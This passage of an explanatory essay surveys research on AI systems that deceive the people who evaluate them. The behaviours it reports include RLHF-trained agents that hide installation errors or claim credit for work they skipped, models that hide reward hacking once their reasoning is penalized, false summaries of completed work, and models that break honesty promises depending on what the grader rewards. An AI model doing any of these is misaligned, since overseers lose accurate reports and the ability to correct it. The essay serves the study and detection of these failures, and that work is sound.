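where *c* is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. For every observation, G′ must average to zero under her beliefs. It must also be possible to get G′ by giving each state a value and adding up the values along a run. The functions that meet both conditions form a *linear subspace*, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by any number, gives another. Lang and colleagues call this subspace the *ambiguity*. If it contains anything besides zero, it has no upper limit, unlike the range of possible answers in a survey with missing responses.

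The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI switched off error messages. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, the developers can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from her choices. Both are actually worth 10, but she would make the same choices if success were worth 20 with error messages off and 0 with them on, or 110 and −90. An AI trained on the values 20 and 0 would hide its errors, even though the developers had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

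In the paper's second example, the ambiguity disappears. The AI installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, an add-on worth 5 points. A failure subtracts 1 point and always appears in the log. A success normally leaves no message, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy is installed or that the AI never tried. The AI can also ask for a long log that reports success, but the evaluator dislikes reading it, so success is then worth only 4 points.

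Here the developers can calculate the value of stopping after Python from runs that the evaluator can't confuse with any others. They take the value of installing Python and then failing at NumPy, add the value of doing nothing, and subtract the value of failing at NumPy without Python. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means success, she values a run with a silent log 4.5 higher than stopping after Python. Dividing this difference by 0.9 gives the true value of NumPy, 5.

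Ordinary RLHF still goes wrong in this example. The table leaves out the value of Python and uses an assumed 50% chance that NumPy installs successfully.

| Policy after installing Python | Actual | As it looks if she is 90% sure | As it looks if she is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Try NumPy with the normal log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Try NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

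The AI learns to skip NumPy but take credit for it when the evaluator is trusting, and to produce the long log when the evaluator is doubtful.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator. They trained a reward model on the evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible runs, then calculated the best policy for that reward model. Ordinary RLHF did not find the truly best policy in any of the four settings in the two tables, but a version that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the first CUDA setting, that version failed and its policy still hid errors. The researchers attributed its success in the second CUDA setting to luck, because the ambiguity was present there too. The experiment confirms the calculations but used no language model or human judges.

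Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so it matters how errors in B affect the inferred returns. Lang and colleagues proved that if the ambiguity vanishes, small enough errors in B cause only small errors in those returns. But an error of 10 percentage points can be too large. Suppose the evaluator is 10% sure that a silent log means success, and developers think she is 20% sure. She values the log at 0.5 more than stopping, so they calculate that NumPy is worth 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. At that value the long log seems best, and the AI overjustifies again. The same 10-point error about the trusting evaluator would give a value of 5.6 and leave the best policy unchanged.

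### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs as a list of *features*, such as how firmly the robot is holding the ball, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events in a computer. Each feature has a value to her, and she judges a video by adding up the values of the features she believes are present. When the robot hand fools her into believing it has grasped the ball, developers who know what she believed can treat her praise as praise for grasping the ball, and train the robot to grasp it.

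They proved that her feedback determines the true returns if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that she would believe had occurred after seeing some observation. This condition fails if, for example, the hand sometimes cracks the ball on the side away from the camera and no video makes the evaluator suspect a crack. Her ratings then contain no information about how bad she thinks cracks are. Developers could fill this gap by showing her simulated scenes in which the crack is visible.

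Assumptions about her values can also help. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button. The evaluator sees the grid only from the side. Some mirror-image arrangements look the same to her, so raising the value of pressing in one and lowering it in the other would leave her feedback unchanged. If developers assume that mirrored and rotated arrangements are equally good, and that only pressing can earn reward, no ambiguity remains.

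Developers don't need the evaluator's exact list of features either. A more detailed list works if each of her features is a weighted sum of the features on it, with weights that also fit her beliefs, and if the longer list leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré make a preliminary proposal for getting such a list from the internal representations of large pretrained networks.

Developers must also know which features each run really has, and this is the hardest requirement. Learning that the evaluator values a firm grasp does little to help training if nobody can tell whether the robot has a firm grasp. The proposal relies on a network to supply this information, so it depends on developers finding out what the network detected that the evaluator missed.

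### Evaluators with only a few minutes

An evaluator with access to the whole outcome may still see only part of it, because she lacks the time or skill to check the rest. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge programs written by language models or the models' answers to questions about long texts. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of incorrect outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for question answering and 18 for programming.

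Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. The models were right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Training had not improved the models' explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. This resembles the underestimation in the software examples. If people approve of correct answers only when the explanation is persuasive, training on approval rewards persuasion as well as correctness.

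### Waiting for the outcome

One response is to ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) considers chatbots that advise people on decisions. Companies often collect ratings right after the conversation, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by making a customer too optimistic about a purchase. The paper proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which a person or a second language model sees a simulated outcome of the decision before rating the advice. The evaluator no longer has to predict the outcome, so the chatbot gains less by misleading them about it.

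How much this helps depends on whether the outcome differs between the cases that the evaluator confuses. In the NumPy example, she could run a program that uses NumPy and find out immediately whether it was installed. She would then see how bad stopping was and prefer the normal log. The same check wouldn't help in the CUDA example, because CUDA is missing both when the AI stopped early and when it hid a failure. To tell those cases apart, she would have to look for whatever harm the failed installation did.

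A simulated outcome is also only a forecast. If the simulator leaves out a product's hidden defect, the rating will not reflect it, and training will favour advice that looks good in the simulator. Waiting for real outcomes avoids this but brings back the delays that led medicine and economics to use proxies.

### Auditing a sample

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap feedback based on partial observations with expensive feedback based on full ones. This could work like the spam filter that asked about a random tenth of its messages. Suppose auditors inspect a random tenth of the runs with silent logs in the first CUDA setting, where a hidden failure looks worth −2 but is really worth −5. If the auditors only correct the ratings of the runs they inspect, the average rating for hidden failures falls only to −2.3. That is still better than the −4 for an open failure, so the AI would go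 on hiding errors.

If developers count each correction ten times, as the spam filter did with its answers, the average rating for hiding falls to −5 and the average for stopping honestly rises from −2 to 1, so the AI no longer gains by hiding. A few audits then have a very large influence, so developers need many of them for a reliable average. The AI must also be unable to predict which runs they will inspect. Audits help only with facts that the auditor can establish, so they can't help when nobody can observe the outcome.

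### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives evaluators more to observe. In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

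Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

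If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, including 11 silent ones, there were 126 at the end, including about 46 silent ones. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. This is another example of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the model's reasoning.

In a comparable run after developers had hidden the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the silence, though it comes from only two runs. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy helps keep the reasoning informative, but training can still reward a final answer that misleads the evaluator.

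The reasoning may also show no sign of a problem even without such a penalty. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that when models misrepresent their work, they often don't write out a plan to do so. Typically, the model writes "Let me summarize what I've done" and then gives a false summary. The study leaves open whether this reflects an intention to deceive or only a habit. Models that cheated more on long tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist, which is weak evidence for a general habit of saying whatever sounds plausible. In either case, a false summary that improves the evaluator's opinion can count as deceptive inflation, and searching the reasoning for a plan to deceive would miss it.

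## Training a model to report hidden facts

A misleading summary would do less harm if developers could ask a model what really happened and rely on its answer. The model may well have the information. Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next. Her words depend on her thoughts, so a good predictor will probably represent something about those thoughts. The developers can score its predictions against what she says, but they have nothing to score a description of her thoughts against, so training doesn't reward accurate descriptions.

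Information is *accessible* if developers can get it out of a model through direct checking or transfer. Developers can directly check a model's prediction of someone's next remark by waiting to hear it. *Transfer* happens when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers some other questions correctly. For example, a program that learned to forecast tomorrow's weather by simulating the atmosphere might also forecast next month's. All other information is *inaccessible*. Whether an intruder secretly controls a computer may be inaccessible, even though what the screen shows is accessible.

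Transfer is hard to rely on because developers who can't check an answer also can't check whether transfer worked. Even a correct answer is of little use if nobody has a reason to trust it.

Another objection is that some of these questions have no unique answer. A model might represent Alice's state of mind with thousands of numbers that match no English sentence. One careful translator might render them as "annoyed" and another as "tired", and there may be no fact about which is right. This is close to the pointers problem, in which a concept people care about matches nothing in the AI's model. The objection is much weaker for questions about plain physical facts, such as whether an object is in a room.

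### A diamond and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera in the vault will show if the AI takes a given sequence of actions. Another part of the AI searches for sequences whose forecast video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

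The predictor can forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft only by predicting that someone will interfere with the camera, so the fact that people need is somewhere in its internal calculations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training the AI to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to answers that are unambiguously wrong, such as "the diamond is in the room" after a thief has carried it away. They leave borderline cases for later and argue that reports of plain facts may be enough to use AI safely.

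The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, the *reporter*, which can read its internal calculations and answers questions in words. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also be right about harder ones. But training could produce two very different reporters:

- The *direct translator* finds the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is and puts it into words.
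- The *human simulator* takes the forecast video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | Yes | No | No |
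| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect picture in front of the camera | Diamond | No | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the cases in the first two rows, where the reporters agree. The reporters therefore get the same score on every question in the training set, and a more accurate score would not separate them. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. An AI that used a human simulator to choose its plans would again have a reason to pick thefts that people can't detect.

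### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas by playing a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other describes a possible AI for which the method would fail.

Developers could start with labels from someone who knows more than the person watching. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool a colleague who sees only the video and the list of actions, and then says what happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the colleague considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates the colleague gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

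But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, and would fail only later, when the AI attacked the camera through some physical effect that no person knew about. AI assistants might help people discover such effects and label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume that this works as well as it could, and still find a counterexample. Training a large network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling science. The vault's AI would then have knowledge that people and their assistants lacked, and the reporter could simulate the best-informed person that the developers' budget allowed.

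Developers could also keep the same labels and add a penalty for complexity, so that training favours the direct translator over the human simulator. The direct translator might be simpler because it only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor, while the human simulator has to model how people reason about whatever they see.

The penalty works only while the predictor is fairly small. Finding the diamond is easy if the predictor represents the room as a handful of objects. But if it represents the room as trillions of atoms, or in terms no physicist would recognize, the rule for finding the diamond may be very long, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Beyond some point the penalty would favour the human simulator, and more strongly as AIs' models of the world became more detailed.

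Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across cases. For example, in two forecasts a thief hides the theft of a diamond behind a picture, and the picture tears a minute later in only one of them. The human simulator reports a theft only in that forecast. Someone who saw both answers together might notice that a later tear cannot affect whether the thief took the diamond. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible cases, and answering truthfully might take less computation.

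Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. Learning to do this may not get harder as the predictor grows, because the difficulty depends mainly on how people check, but direct translation does get harder. They consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might give the direct translator a large advantage.

These counterexamples are all possible, but not necessarily likely. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can find one possible AI that defeats it, because they want methods that will still work if AI overtakes people quickly and without clear warnings. A developer who has to train a model next month could reasonably use a method whose only known counterexample is far-fetched. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case, and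 a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

To make the problem precise, Friedl and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*. Each point in the diagram is a variable, which can be a chance event, a decision, or a reward, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent sees that variable when it decides. The diagram therefore shows which variables the agent can observe and which are hidden from it, and it can show the same for an evaluator.

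In one example, an agent has to say whether a piece of code is correct. Let *Y* be the true answer, *D* the agent's answer and *E* the answer the evaluator believes is right. The agent's reward is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

Friedl and colleagues then separate two properties of an answer. The answer *D* = *y* is *truthful* if *Y* really equals *y*. It is *honest* if the agent considers no other value more probable. If P_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world and *o* for what it has observed, honesty means that

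P_A(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_A(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every other value *y′*

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. If he relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but wrong. Another referee has perfect linesmen but mistakenly thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest but wrong, because his model of the linesmen is bad.

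If the developers can check every answer against the truth, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. For example, the patient with two positive results out of three had a 75% chance of being ill. The honest answer, "ill", is wrong a quarter of the time but still gets an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for "healthy".

Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for some agents. The agent's observations must determine the value of *Y*, and the agent must choose a nearly optimal policy under every change to its environment, such as a jammed wind gauge. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent this capable must have learned a nearly correct causal model. Their result covers almost all environments in which the best action depends on the circumstances and the agent's action affects only its reward. Once the errors in the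 agent's probabilities for *Y* are below one half, the agent also considers the true value the most probable.

Evaluators make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether the agent can predict them. Suppose an evaluator misjudges a random 10% of programs. The agent can't tell which ones, so the true answer is still its best choice. Now suppose the evaluator overlooks one particular kind of bug 60% of the time. For programs with that bug, "correct" matches the evaluator's verdict more often than "incorrect" does, so an agent that maximizes reward will call these programs correct although its own model shows that they are not.

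Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes like these, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. They call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator could be another program.

### The impossibility theorem

Would perfect feedback solve the problem? Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code with subtler bugs than any in the training set. Friedl and colleagues prove that the agent may still turn out to be an evaluation simulator. The proof goes as follows:

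1. Consider two goals, "give the answer that is most probably true" and "give the answer that the evaluator will believe".
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same answers are best for both goals there.
3. Outside training there are cases where she is wrong, and in those cases the two goals call for different answers.
4. If the training method might produce any agent that does as well as possible in training, it might produce one that pursues the evaluator's approval. That agent will give false answers where it can tell that she will be wrong.

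An honest agent and an evaluation simulator behave identically throughout training, so the developers cannot tell from that behavior which one they have.

Friedl and colleagues say the result rules out any feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour and is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem also assumes that the strategy is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training. They call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The conclusion is then not very surprising, because developers who can't rule out an evaluation simulator can't be certain of avoiding one. The theorem is still useful because it shows that better feedback on the training questions is not enough. Developers also need a reason to think that training favours honest agents when the feedback does not.

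The theorem gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with a training method that produces an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000. Real training methods have inductive biases, and if developers had good evidence that their method favoured honesty, it would not be indifferent in the theorem's sense.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes encouraging the right generalization by varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model the quality each time. When developers use the model, they ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would reward. An evaluation simulator could also do perfectly in this training by simulating whichever evaluator the developers describe. The method therefore depends on whether the pattern the model learns from weak and strong evaluators extends to the truth, which is another case of transfer.

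Economists have long known how to get private information out of people. A suitable scoring rule pays forecasters the most, on average, if they state their real probabilities, and in some auctions bidders do best by bidding what an object is worth to them. In both cases people can gain from being honest, because the forecaster gets paid once the outcome is known and the winning bidder gets the object. Friedl and colleagues point out that a trained model has to be honest without gaining anything from it. A scoring rule also can't be applied to an outcome that nobody ever observes.

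The theorem does not cover methods that look inside the model, but looking inside does not solve the problem by itself. The reporter in the vault example can read all of the predictor's internal calculations and may still become a human simulator, because people train it only on answers they can check. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. They leave open what an honest answer would be when a question refers to something missing from the agent's model.

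### Reading answers from internal activity

As a language model processes a text, its internal units produce lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, which can be used to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. Researchers choose the weights using statements they already know to be true or false, then test the probe on others.

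In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the text, then tested probes on them. The probes could often recover the correct answer when a model's own answer was wrong (*Split Personality Training*, 2026). They worked best on the middle layers, where the model's knowledge was often represented independently of its final output (*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, 2026).

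Mallen and colleagues measured how well a score separates true statements from false ones. The model's own answers did this much less well when Bob was present. The best probe closed 89% of that gap, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

This is good evidence that a model can give a wrong answer while still representing the right one, but weaker evidence against human simulators. The researchers knew the correct answer to every question, so a probe for "what a well-informed person would say" would have done as well as a probe for the truth. To tell these probes apart, researchers would need questions that well-informed people get wrong, and another way to find the right answers.

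In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method looks for a pattern in the activations that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as their probabilities of being true must. But many other properties pass the same test. For example, if a text mentions what a character thinks, the pattern could track whether that character agrees with a statement, which also flips when the statement is negated.

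Consistency narrows the candidates but isn't enough to identify the truth, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this matters in practice. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and the method often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was favourable. When they added a character's opinion, the method could detect that opinion instead.

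### Do models side with their graders?

The choice between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator also arises for models that carry out tasks. A model that does whatever its grader rewards behaves like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

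Researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, a model whose goal was to please users might have inferred that users shared it. If the tasks themselves had stated the preferences, a capable model might have recognized that it was being tested.

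The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly showed whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

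| Version of o3 | If the grader supposedly rewards completing the task | If the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, although someone who saw only the 9% might have concluded that it was the more honest version. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend for harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, although its strength varied from test to test. They also found that changing beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original model.

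These results show that reinforcement learning can produce models that follow the grader rather than the developers, and that in this run the tendency grew during training. They don't show how common the problem is in released models, which go through safety training. The tasks involved code, and models might behave differently on other tasks. The experiment also didn't include questions about facts that no evaluator could check. Still, the results make it harder to assume that training will settle on the intended goal when the feedback fits both that goal and another.

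Models may also take the grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about training episodes in which neither the task nor Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned grading. A monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the episodes sampled. For Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that the representation was affecting what the model did.

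### Translating internal activity into text

A probe detects only what its designers chose to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead turn activations into ordinary text. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

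This reward does not require the descriptions to be true. If both copies exchanged the words "diamond" and "fake", the reconstructions would be just as accurate, just as the medical-test model fits equally well when "ill" and "healthy" are swapped. A complete swap is unlikely because both copies begin with the ordinary meanings of words, but the reconstruction score would be the same if one happened. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their main findings with independent methods. They also report that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

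Anthropic used the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model seemed to represent that it was being tested but didn't say so. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, such descriptions appeared for 26% of the problems in a standard coding test, but in under 1% of conversations with ordinary users who had agreed to share their data. A difference this large would be surprising if the descriptions were mostly made up.

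Individual descriptions are less dependable because they can contain false claims and change with the layer of the network that the tool reads. Auditors therefore need to confirm even recurring themes separately. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns against rewarding models for harmless-looking descriptions. This could teach a model to produce activations that look harmless when translated, just as the penalty in Google's accidental training run led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

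Developers have growing reasons to use these tools anyway. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's researchers are concerned that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods that inspect a model's activations directly.
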